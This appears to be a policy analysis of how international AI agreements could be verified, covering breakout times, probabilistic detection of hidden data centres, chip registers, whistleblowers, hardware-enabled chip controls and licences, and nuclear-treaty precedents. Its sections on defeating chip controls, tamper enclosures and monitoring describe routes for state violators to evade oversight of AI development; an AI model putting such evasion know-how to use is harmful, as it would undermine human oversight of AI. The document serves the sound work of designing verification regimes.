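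The growth premise is very demanding. The compute stock has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, which would give an 18-fold increase in three years and shorten a one-year takeoff to seven weeks. Plan A's scenario also starts from a large base, about 200 million H100e in early 2029. A stock a hundred times larger would need about six times as much electricity as the world generates today, at late 2025's efficiency of roughly 900,000 H100e per gigawatt. Chips will become more efficient, and the scenario relies on robots to build much of the new industry. But Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan as a wish list, not a prediction, so the plan's growth rates are poor evidence of what a real agreement would face.

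The fivefold speed-up is the most important number, but it is an AI Futures Project estimate, and no one has observed a takeoff to test it against. The table shows how much smaller speed-ups would shorten a one-year takeoff.

| Speed-up for each tenfold increase in chips | Takeoff after a 100-fold increase | After a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
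| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |

Even these figures assume that more chips shorten every step. Some steps have to happen in sequence, as when a long experiment must end before the next can be planned. If such steps took up 30 days of the original year, the takeoff would last at least 30 days however many chips the violator had. This makes the one-day figure hard to believe, but a takeoff of a few weeks would still leave very little time to respond.

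The year is only an example. Without the deal, a shortage of compute might have prevented a takeoff altogether. Davidson points out that the deal could then make matters worse, because the accumulated chips would remove the shortage. The case for compute bottlenecks is therefore reassuring about a violator with few chips, but much less so about one that seizes a large declared stock.

Davidson's figures also leave out the gain from adopting banned methods. By the 2030s many companies and countries might have enough chips to try a breakout. Each would have some reason to move first if it suspected the others. Plan A's main protection is each side's threat to destroy the other's data centres, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out.

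Davidson tentatively proposes to stop adding chips and let software advance slowly instead. He admits that software leaks more easily than chips and that efficient methods can make AI harder to oversee. But a freeze on chips is easier to reverse than a buildup, because parties can add chips later but will be reluctant to destroy a vast stock once they have built it. He is unsure which approach is safer overall, and reversibility seems to be the best reason for his preference.

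### Why a small covert project may stay slow

The AI Futures Project is more confident that hidden projects would fall behind. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, argues that a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the openly monitored ones. In one branch of Plan A's scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e, a tiny fraction of what lawful developers use.

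Davidson's own rule supports this. If speed changes fivefold with every tenfold change in chips, a project with a tenth as many chips moves a fifth as fast. Suppose a leading developer with 20 million H100e would complete the takeoff in a year. A project with 500,000, a fortieth as many, would need about 13 years if it learned nothing from outside. Leaked methods would shorten that, and under full research transparency most methods would leak.

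The two positions are compatible because they concern different violators. A covert breakout on hidden chips is slow because it lacks compute, and the growing stock of lawful chips does not speed it up. An open breakout on declared chips gets faster with every chip the parties install. If a party secretly used its declared data centres for a takeoff that lasted two weeks, inspectors who checked records once a month might miss it entirely.

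### The level at which progress is frozen

An agreement that freezes AI at a higher capability level shortens breakout time in two ways. The violator has less progress left to make, and every party has AI systems that are better at AI research.

Suppose the hidden site, with human researchers only, would make its algorithms 1.5 times as efficient each year. The capability gap is the factor by which efficiency must improve before the site can reach the dangerous capability in a 145-day run. The time needed for research is then

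ln(gap) ÷ (s × ln 1.5),

where s is how many times faster AI makes the research. The table compares three imagined freezes. The covert breakout times include 11 months for building the site, the run and later testing. The last column gives the training time alone for a party that openly uses two million declared H100e and finds no better methods.

| Freeze | Gap | Speed-up from AI (s) | Research time | Covert breakout time | Open run on declared chips |
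|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 1 | 17 years | 18 years | 20 years |
| Middle | 100 | 2 | 5.7 years | 6.6 years | 2 years |
| Late | 10 | 10 | 7 months | 18 months | 10 weeks |

If the other parties needed eight months to prove a violation and four more to stop it, they would have 17 years to spare against the covert project after an early freeze and six months after a late one. Against the open run after a late freeze, they would barely have enough time even if they detected it immediately. If later testing took two months, breakout would take about 4.4 months, less than two weeks more than the four months they need to respond. If the loop compounds, s keeps rising during the project, so the late-freeze figures are too long.

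The gaps are invented, and nobody knows how far today's models are from the capabilities that governments fear most. The speed-ups are easier to estimate. Anthropic judges that its research has sped up by less than a factor of two, which suggests that an agreement reached in late 2026 would start somewhere between the early and middle rows for speed-up. Claude's share of the work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so delaying the agreement by a year or two could shorten breakout time considerably.

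This gives negotiators a reason to base the limit on how much a model can help with AI research, even if they fear a different capability. A model that poses little danger itself may still help a covert project build a dangerous one. Lowering the limit later would not fully restore the lost time, because a party could keep a copy of its best research model and run it at the hidden site.

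## How long cheating would go undetected

Other governments would notice an open breakout almost at once. *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a US National Academies study of how to find undeclared weapons, excludes open breakout because a state that openly takes material from declared stocks gives timely warning. The detection time of a covert project is much harder to predict, so it is best expressed as a probability.

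### Detection time as a probability

Gan models findings as random events that arrive at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one finding within w months is then

1 − e^(−mw),

and the average wait is 1 ÷ m months. The table gives the results for several average waits.

| Average wait for a finding | Found within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
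| 3 months | 86% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 6 months | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 12 months | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 24 months | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 48 months | 12% | 22% | 39% |

The hidden site of 100,000 H100e in the running example needs about 11 months to break out. If a response takes four months, inspectors have about seven months to prove the violation. They have a 44% chance of doing so if the average wait for proof is 12 months, and would need an average wait of about three months to have a 90% chance.

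Using several methods shortens the time to detect cheating, because their detection rates add up if the methods work independently. If satellites alone would take 24 months on average and informants alone would take 12, together they would take eight. But a project with good security is likely to be harder to find by every method at once, so the real gain is probably smaller.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, but a project is easier to detect at some times than at others. Suppose the rate is 0.10 a month during four months of construction, when many contractors come and go, and 0.04 once a small staff is running the site. The monthly rates add up to 0.52 by the end of month seven, which gives a 41% chance of a finding. Most of that chance comes from the construction period, so an agreement that lets a party build and equip the site legally would lose most of it.

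### From first signal to accepted proof

In Gan's model, a finding is true and public as soon as it arrives. Real detection has more steps. The project first has to produce a signal, such as heat from a building or an unusual order for cooling equipment. Someone then has to notice the signal, analysts have to work out what it means and who is responsible, and other governments have to accept their conclusion as proof.

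Syria's secret reactor at al-Kibar shows that years can separate these steps. According to US officials, construction began in 2001. Satellites could photograph the building, but its outer shell disguised its purpose, and Israel identified it as a reactor only in early 2007, with the help of photographs from inside. Israel bombed it that September. The United States published its evidence in April 2008, and the IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. Attribution took about six years and international acceptance another four. A response that depended on an IAEA finding would have come far too late.

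Even strong physical evidence may not convince everyone. In 1949 US aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that some senior US officials "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that the American monopoly was over, and that colleagues had to show them further intelligence. According to the article, governments would take longer to recognise the first superintelligent AI, since its arrival would probably leave no evidence comparable to the debris.

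The later steps use up time even when they go smoothly. If confirming a signal always takes L months, the chance of proving the violation in time is

1 − e^(−m(w − L)).

If confirmation takes three months, as Heinonen allowed for environmental samples from Iran, the chance of catching the hidden site in time falls from 44% to 28%. If it takes more than seven months, no amount of monitoring could produce proof in time.

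The terms of the agreement can shorten these steps. The National Academies point out that if a state has declared all its nuclear weapons, any undeclared weapon that is found is a violation unless the state promptly explains it. Likewise, if a state had registered all its chips, finding a hall of unregistered ones would establish a violation unless the state promptly explained them. Circumstantial evidence is harder to use. Inconsistent records, for example, may show that chips are missing but not where inspectors should look for them.

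### How false alarms add to the delay

Suppose one of 1,000 large data centres is a hidden AI site, and analysts have a screening method that flags 90% of hidden sites but also 2% of innocent ones. These rates are invented, but the problem is general. The method produces about 20 false alarms, so any one flagged site has only about a 4% chance of being the hidden one. A single team that needs two weeks per site would take about ten months to investigate all the flagged sites. If the hidden site is among them, the team would reach it after about five months on average, which uses up most of the seven-month window.

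More inspection teams would get through the list of flagged sites faster, but each visit to an innocent site may expose commercial or military secrets, so the host government has a reason to resist. Analysts could instead demand stronger evidence before they flag a site. That would reduce false alarms, but they would miss more real violations or recognise them later.

False alarms also make governments slower to accept proof. After several wrong accusations, they may doubt a correct one, and the accused government can repeat the innocent explanation that was true last time.

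### What each kind of monitoring could find

Researchers have mostly rated monitoring methods by feasibility or by the size of site they can find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for instance, ranks 28 mechanisms by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. No one appears to have published an estimate of the average detection time for any of the five kinds of monitoring in the table, so the last column gives the closest available figure.

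| Monitoring | What it can reveal | Time until a signal | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence alone | large sites, purchases, talk among staff | unpredictable | finds most unconcealed sites above about 10,000 H100e |
| Chip register with inspections | chips missing from declared sites | up to the interval between counts | 0.1–1.4% of world compute might escape |
| Continuous monitoring of declared data centres | forbidden work on declared chips | potentially hours or days | none |
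| Whistleblower schemes | anything insiders know | unpredictable | none |
| Near-real-time reports from chips | location and use of chips with the function | potentially minutes or hours | none |

**National intelligence.** In an early survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) called for warning signs that are both early and reliable. They listed methods a government can use without the other side's permission, including satellite images, electricity data, customs records and financial intelligence. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how well such methods work as sites get smaller. In one test they cite, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100e, but missed all four smaller ones.

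Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers that would look out of place on a building that size. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

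Electricity records are similarly limited because cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. An analyst who found an unexplained steady load would still have to find out what was using the power.

These results are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The hidden site in the running example is at the top of this range, but after two years of algorithmic progress at g = 3, a site near the bottom could do the same work.

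Intelligence is more useful if inspectors can follow it up. Visiting 1,000 candidate sites at ten a month would take more than eight years, and a hidden site would go unvisited for about four years on average. If intelligence narrowed the list to 50, inspectors could visit them all in five months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images and inspections with information from companies that supply specialised data centre equipment. It cautions that inspectors would still struggle to find well-hidden sites with strong security.

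Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. If inspectors counted every declared chip once a quarter, they would notice a diversion after six weeks on average and three months at most, so they could find it while the hidden site was still under construction.

A register cannot reveal the loss of chips that were never on it. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, measured in H100e, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten sites like the one in the example. The AI Futures Project estimates, as quoted in a comment on its *Additional research for Plan A*, that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation".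 The estimate assumes a competent effort that begins a year before the deal, and it does not cover how long the compute could stay hidden.

If the agreement also requires every new chip to be tracked from the factory, inspectors only have to search for old hidden chips. The chance of finding them is probably highest at the start, when companies still have recent sales records and staff remember where the equipment went.

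*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed an early system for checking how chips in declared data centres are used. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in their memory, and inspectors would later retrieve copies from a sample of chips. The developer would have to show which training run had produced those weights, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run to check the developer's account.

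Inspectors can look for forbidden training by checking a small random sample of chips. If a party uses 100,000 of its two million declared chips for forbidden training, 5% of its chips hold saved copies that are evidence of it. The chance of finding at least one of these chips in a random sample of n is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 90% when n is 45. This calculation assumes that the party cannot erase or fake the saved copies, and that inspectors can recognise a forbidden run from them.

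The checks also have to be frequent. Together, the two million chips could finish the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a week, and a monthly check would have only about a 23% chance of falling during it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) objects that a system that finds a run only after the party has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He recommends checks during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

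*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes equipment that could provide such checks. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, and separate sensors would measure power use, so that analysts could compare both with the work the operator had declared. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance in several independent ways, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under pressure. Until they are, detection within hours or days is only a design goal. The equipment also wouldn't help detect cheating at a site that inspectors don't know about.

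**Whistleblowers.** Insiders can reveal a hidden site that satellites and chip counts have missed. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Wasil and colleagues cite awards of $83 million in a case against the bank Merrill Lynch. A state running a secret project has far more power over its staff than a bank does and could stop them from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower schemes and interviews to be effective, but Baker and colleagues think this is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

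The more insiders a project has, the more likely it is that at least one will report it. Suppose each insider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others.

| People who know | Average wait for a report | Chance of a report within 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 years | 6% |
| 1,000 | 12 months | 44% |
| 10,000 | about 5 weeks | over 99% |

This supports part of the case in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The paper argues that if a party spread a training run over tens of thousands of small sites, each below the registration limit of 16 H100s, so many technicians would have to visit them that someone would report the network. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret but doesn't estimate how long discovery would take. The argument is weaker for a single well-guarded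 site with a few hundred staff. People in a secret project also influence one another, so fear or loyalty could keep even a large group silent. If someone did report the project, inspectors would still have to confirm the report.

Chips could automatically report their location or use, which would almost eliminate the wait for a signal from any chip with this function. A chip can show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers several servers in known places. MIRI's *Summary* of the work by Scher and Thiergart cautions that current security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from faking the answers, and fast reports are little use if they are false. Chips already in use would need added hardware. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one suitable device in less than two years.

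### Hidden nuclear sites as a reference class

AI treaties have no track record, but past nuclear programmes offer a rough check on these numbers. The table gives approximate times from the start of construction to public exposure.

| Site | Construction began | Public exposure | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran (enrichment) | around 2000 | August 2002 | about 2 years |
| Fordow, Iran (enrichment) | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2 to 3 years |
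| al-Kibar, Syria (reactor) | 2001 | September 2007 to April 2008 | 6 to 7 years |
| Tarmiya, Iraq (enrichment) | around 1987 | mid-1991 | about 4 years |

An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, and the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the one at Fordow days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. Inspectors uncovered the extent of Iraq's programme only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. By then Iraq had been working on secret enrichment for most of a decade, so the detection time would be much longer if measured from the start of the programme than from the construction of one plant.

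The average of the four is a little under four years. If inspectors took an average of four years to find a hidden AI site, they would have about a 14% chance of finding it within seven months.

The true average for nuclear sites may be longer, because the table omits plants that are still secret or that a state closed without anyone noticing, and nobody knows how many there are. But a site can also become public well after it is first detected. Western intelligence agencies had watched Fordow for some time before their governments announced it, so they detected it sooner than the table suggests.

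Detection time also depends on the agreement's rules. When Iran began building Natanz, its agreement with the IAEA required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building it in secret was not in itself a violation. The IAEA gained wider powers after the failures in Iraq. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* finds no known major failures in the later systems that checked missile treaties and nuclear tests. Those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating and detected all of them. This record is encouraging, but it would not include violations that went undetected.

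A hidden AI site could be harder to detect than a hidden nuclear site because a party might build it in months instead of years, leaving less time for mistakes and leaks. But an agreement that tracked chips from the start would make detection easier by giving inspectors better information than they had about Iraq or Syria. The nuclear record is therefore a poor basis for a precise estimate, though it suggests that negotiators should not assume cheating would be detected within a few months without strong inspection rights.

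### How many inspections are enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors chances to spy. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

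Daley emphasises that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. If seismographs recorded 100 ambiguous events in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose events at random, three inspections would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test site and seven a 53% chance. If only one event were a secret test, the chances would be 3% and 7%. Inspectors with good intelligence could choose better than at random, but the difference between three and seven inspections would still matter more against a series of tests than against one. An AI agreement is closer to the single-test case, because one training run may be the whole violation.

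Technical arguments didn't settle the dispute because each side could choose its assumptions. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters pointed to the practical difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects similar arguments over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly. The formula doesn't determine how much risk of missing the hidden site a government should accept. In the running example, a government that accepts a 50% risk needs an average detection time of about ten months, while one that accepts only a 10% risk needs three months.

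Better monitoring does not necessarily make an agreement easier to reach. A government that fears spying will limit what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying. AI may speed up this cycle, because the tools that detect forbidden training in a data centre's records can also reveal military or commercial secrets.

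Daley's main suggestion is that the two countries test monitoring systems jointly before negotiators commit to a position. Their experts would measure what each system detects, how quickly it gives warning and what secrets it reveals. An international group of scientists did similar work on nuclear tests for two decades, and negotiators later used its ideas in the comprehensive test-ban treaty. Daley thinks an AI group would have to work in much shorter cycles and produce results it can revise as the technology changes.

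## How long hardware controls on chips would hold

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a device or function in or on a chip that reports what the chip is doing or limits what it can do. Reports can shorten detection time if nobody fakes them. Limits can lengthen breakout time because a violator has to disable them before it can use the chips for forbidden training. The delay could range from nothing to several months, depending mostly on how many chips the violator must alter and whether it worked out in advance how to alter them.

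### Which controls exist

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a secure enclosure. This "guarantee processor" could report on the chip's work, using a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It could also block forbidden work, such as training a model above a FLOP limit before the model has passed safety tests, or require an operating licence, a signed permission for that one chip, and stop the chip when the licence runs out.

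In late 2026, only reporting is in wide commercial use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where a customer's chips are, covers more than 100,000 chips (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). That is probably at most a few percent of the world's stock. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use the software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A location check based on how long a chip takes to answer a signal is still a prototype, though *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey 2026) mentions a demonstration on H100s.

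AI chips that block forbidden training or need a renewable licence remain proposals. Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler limit that would let perhaps 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but very slowly with the outside. The group could still run models that answer users' questions, but it could not usefully contribute to a large training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and inspectors who can visit and monitor the chips.

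The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

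The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the department a year to do this and would accept periodic inspections instead of any function on the chip. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act becomes law. Rehman also points out that owners could move incriminating equipment before an inspection they expect.

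The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

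The Chip Security Act would not make chips block workloads or expire. According to *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, one of its clauses specifies that no kill switch is required. Nvidia opposes kill switches because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Foster plans a separate bill in 2027 that would require licences to run advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The Chip Security Act covers only exports, so it would leave out chips inside the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

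### Time to defeat

To defeat a control, a violator has to develop a method that works and then apply it to enough chips:

time to defeat = development time + (number of chips × hours per chip) ÷ (technicians × hours worked per day).

No one appears to have published values for these inputs, so these figures are hypothetical. If 100,000 chips need one technician-hour each, 500 technicians working eight hours a day would finish in 25 days.

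This would hardly delay the hidden site in the running example. The site takes four months to set up, and if technicians alter the chips during that time, breakout still takes about 11 months.

The delay matters far more in an open breakout. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 14.5 million chip-days, so a party with two million declared H100e could finish it in seven days if nothing restricted the chips. Suppose a technician must alter each chip before it can join the run, and 500 technicians can alter 4,000 chips a day. Even if each chip starts work immediately after being altered, the chips will have done 2,000 × t² chip-days of work after t days, so the run takes 85 days. With 5,000 technicians, it takes 27 days.

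A flaw in the control's software could remove this delay. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might exploit such a flaw to free a very large number of chips from the control quickly, without physical work on each one.

Development time offers little protection because a violator can develop a way to defeat the controls in secret before it touches a declared chip. If a small team needs 18 months to find a method and technicians need 25 days to apply it, the time to defeat is about 19 months, but the other parties may have only the last 25 days to notice. An agreement could forbid such research, so that breakout time officially started earlier, but inspectors would be unlikely to find a few engineers with a handful of chips. Negotiators should count development time as zero unless the design is new or its makers have just fixed the flaw that the violator relied on.

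Researchers broke the physical protections of some commercial chips in 2025. Aarne and Petrie argue that commercial designers usually prepare for weaker attackers than states and hurry to release new products. They suggest that rival governments design the controls together, or that each bloc supplies its own guarantee processor and the device locks if the two give different results. Either approach would make it harder for the country that makes the chips to hide a backdoor in the controls. They also suggest letting independent researchers attack randomly chosen devices, which could reveal flaws before a violator uses them.

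### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof designs

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a device but does not stop them. A tamper-proof enclosure is supposed to make opening the device useless, for example by destroying the chip. Real enclosures fall short of this, so their practical value depends on how much work they add and how many chips the violator loses. The table uses invented assumptions to estimate how many days 500 technicians would need to obtain 100,000 working chips.

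| Design | Hours per chip | Chips the violator must open | Days added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident seal | 0.1 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| Enclosure that is slow to open | 1 | 100,000 | 25 |
| Enclosure that also destroys half the chips | 1 | 200,000 | 50 |
| Enclosure that destroys nine in ten | 1 | 1 million | 250 |

A seal adds almost no breakout time, but it can shorten detection time. If inspectors examined a large enough random sample of declared chips every month, they would find broken seals about two weeks after the break, on average. Seals don't help at a site that inspectors don't know about, or against a party that breaks out openly.

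Destroying chips also makes cheating harder to hide, because a party that lost 900,000 chips would have to explain where they went. Aarne and Petrie suggest that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. They do not expect early enclosures to withstand a state with unrestricted access, so they would add random inspections, cameras and a log of when each chip was switched off.

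### Chips altered at the factory

A party could avoid most of the technicians' work by altering chips during production. As one safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If testers select each device with probability p, the chance that they select at least one of n altered devices is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This gives a chance of 63% for a batch of 1,000 altered devices, 10% for a batch of 100 and over 99% for a batch of 5,000. Sampling would almost certainly catch the 100,000 chips needed for the hidden site, but it would probably miss a batch of only a few altered devices. A violator might need only one to copy a dangerous model out of a protected data centre.

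The 63% figure also holds only if the tests detect every altered device in the sample. If they detected one in ten, the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 would fall to about 10%. If they could not detect the alteration, a larger sample would not help. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that a violator could not arrange to buy the altered ones.

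### Short and long licences

If the other parties refuse to renew a violator's licences, the violator can use its unaltered chips only until those licences expire. The table shows how long the example run would take on two million declared H100e. It assumes that the violator starts just after a renewal, gets no further licences, and immediately begins altering chips at one technician-hour each.

| Control | Run with 500 technicians | Run with 5,000 technicians |
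|---|---|---|
| Chips refuse the run from the start | 85 days | 27 days |
| One-day licence | 79 days | 25 days |
| Three-day licence | 65 days | 21 days |
| Seven-day licence | 17 days | 9 days |
| Licence of 30 days or more | 7 days | 7 days |

With 500 technicians, a one-day licence adds 72 days and a seven-day licence adds about ten. A monthly or yearly licence adds none, because the run ends before the licence does. Even a one-day licence works only if the other parties detect the run and refuse renewal within a day.

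Aarne and Petrie suggest that early versions of the control software could expire after about a month, which would force every chip to install corrections. A one-month expiry would be too slow to stop an open run on a large stock, but it could work against chips that disappear from declared sites. If inspectors noticed the loss and the issuer refused renewal, chips taken to a hidden site would stop working during the four months needed to build it, unless technicians altered them.

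Negotiators would also have to decide who issues the licences. A government that issues its own licences can keep its violating chips running, while one that depends on a rival for them risks losing lawful computing in a dispute. If every party must approve each renewal or software update, any of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. Letting one party extend an old version on its own avoids this, but that party could secretly keep some of its chips on outdated rules. Short licences make these disputes more urgent because lawful work would stop within days.

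### Verification-only and rule-enforcing agreements

Under a verification-only agreement, chips can run anything but report their work, and the parties rely on the threat of retaliation to deter violations. Under a rule-enforcing agreement, chips block forbidden work and accept new rules only if all or most parties sign them. Aarne and Petrie point out that no party can then abandon the rules suddenly. A party could still leave gradually by making chips without the controls, but this would give the others time to react.

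But rule enforcement also gives a well-prepared cheater a longer lead. Suppose one country has secretly found a way around the controls, and its rival discovers the forbidden run after 30 days. If the controls only verify compliance, the rival can start its own run at once and is 30 days behind. If they enforce the rules, they still block such a run on the rival's chips. If the rival then needs six months to develop its own way around the controls and 25 days to apply it, it starts almost eight months behind. The cheater could also block any change to the rules by withholding its signature.

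Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals to show why this matters. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each country, neither gains by cheating as long as

value of winning the race × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning after cheating first < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is stable while the cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie expect fast verification to keep that chance close to 50%, because the rival can respond quickly. The longer lead under rule enforcement could push the chance above 74%. The threshold falls to 56% if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement. The model also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit may understate the temptation to cheat.

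They conclude that a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable, unless a short burst of rule-breaking could bring a decisive advantage. In 2025 they thought this implausible, because with near-real-time reports the burst would have to succeed within hours. This reasoning is weaker for very large stocks of chips, since 20 million H100e could finish the example run in 17 hours.

Their conclusion is weaker for a country that fears the capability itself. Restarting its own development would not solve that country's problem, and it gains more from the weeks that enforcement adds to an open breakout. A verification-only agreement also leaves every chip ready for forbidden work if the agreement collapses.

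### Chips without controls

These delays apply only to chips that have the controls, and almost all chips in use today lack them. If manufacturers added controls to every new chip and the world's stock of computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, about 60% of it would then be in controlled chips. But a party that still had two million H100e of older chips without controls could finish the example run on them in a week.

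Aarne and Petrie propose a census of older chips and hope that governments could recall some of them to add the controls. If modifying each chip took one technician an hour, 10,000 technicians would need a year to modify 20 million chips. If they had to wait two years for a suitable device, and the stock of chips without controls kept growing at its current rate, they would have almost seven times as many chips to modify.

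## How long a response would take

Controls on chips can delay a violator, but other governments still have to stop it. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in "After Detection—What?", a 1961 Foreign Affairs article written while governments were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that detection alone would not deter a government that expected to discourage, evade or absorb the reaction. In the running example, the other parties need four months to respond to a proven violation, but an agreement's text can't guarantee that they will act that quickly.

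*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) sorts the possible consequences of a detected violation into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) reports that Iklé expected little from most of these. He thought that the reaction of world opinion fades quickly, and that sanctions are hard to keep up because the injured government may value other policies more than punishing a past violation. He also thought that restorative measures deter weakly, because a cheater gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does.

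Suppose cheating is worth G to a country and the chance of being caught in time is p. If getting caught only cancels the gain, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G on average, which is positive unless timely detection is certain. If getting caught also brings a penalty P, cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × P. At the 44% chance of timely detection calculated for the hidden site, the penalty would have to be at least about 1.3 times the gain to deter cheating. Iklé favoured punitive measures, such as a military buildup that leaves the violator worse off than before it cheated. He acknowledged that the injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk an arms race.

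Roberts adds two reasons why governments may take a long time to decide. They may distrust the accuser's evidence, as many US allies did in the 1980s when the United States alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. They may also have little at stake, as when Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

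### Iran: the time allowed and the time taken

The 2015 nuclear deal set deadlines for inspecting suspicious sites and for responding to violations. Once inspectors formally asked to visit an undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to reach an arrangement with them. A commission of the deal's members then had seven days to rule on the dispute, by at least five votes out of eight, and Iran had three days to comply. The Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* gives the total as 24 days. This period counts as detection time, because the visit was meant to establish whether Iran had broken the rules.

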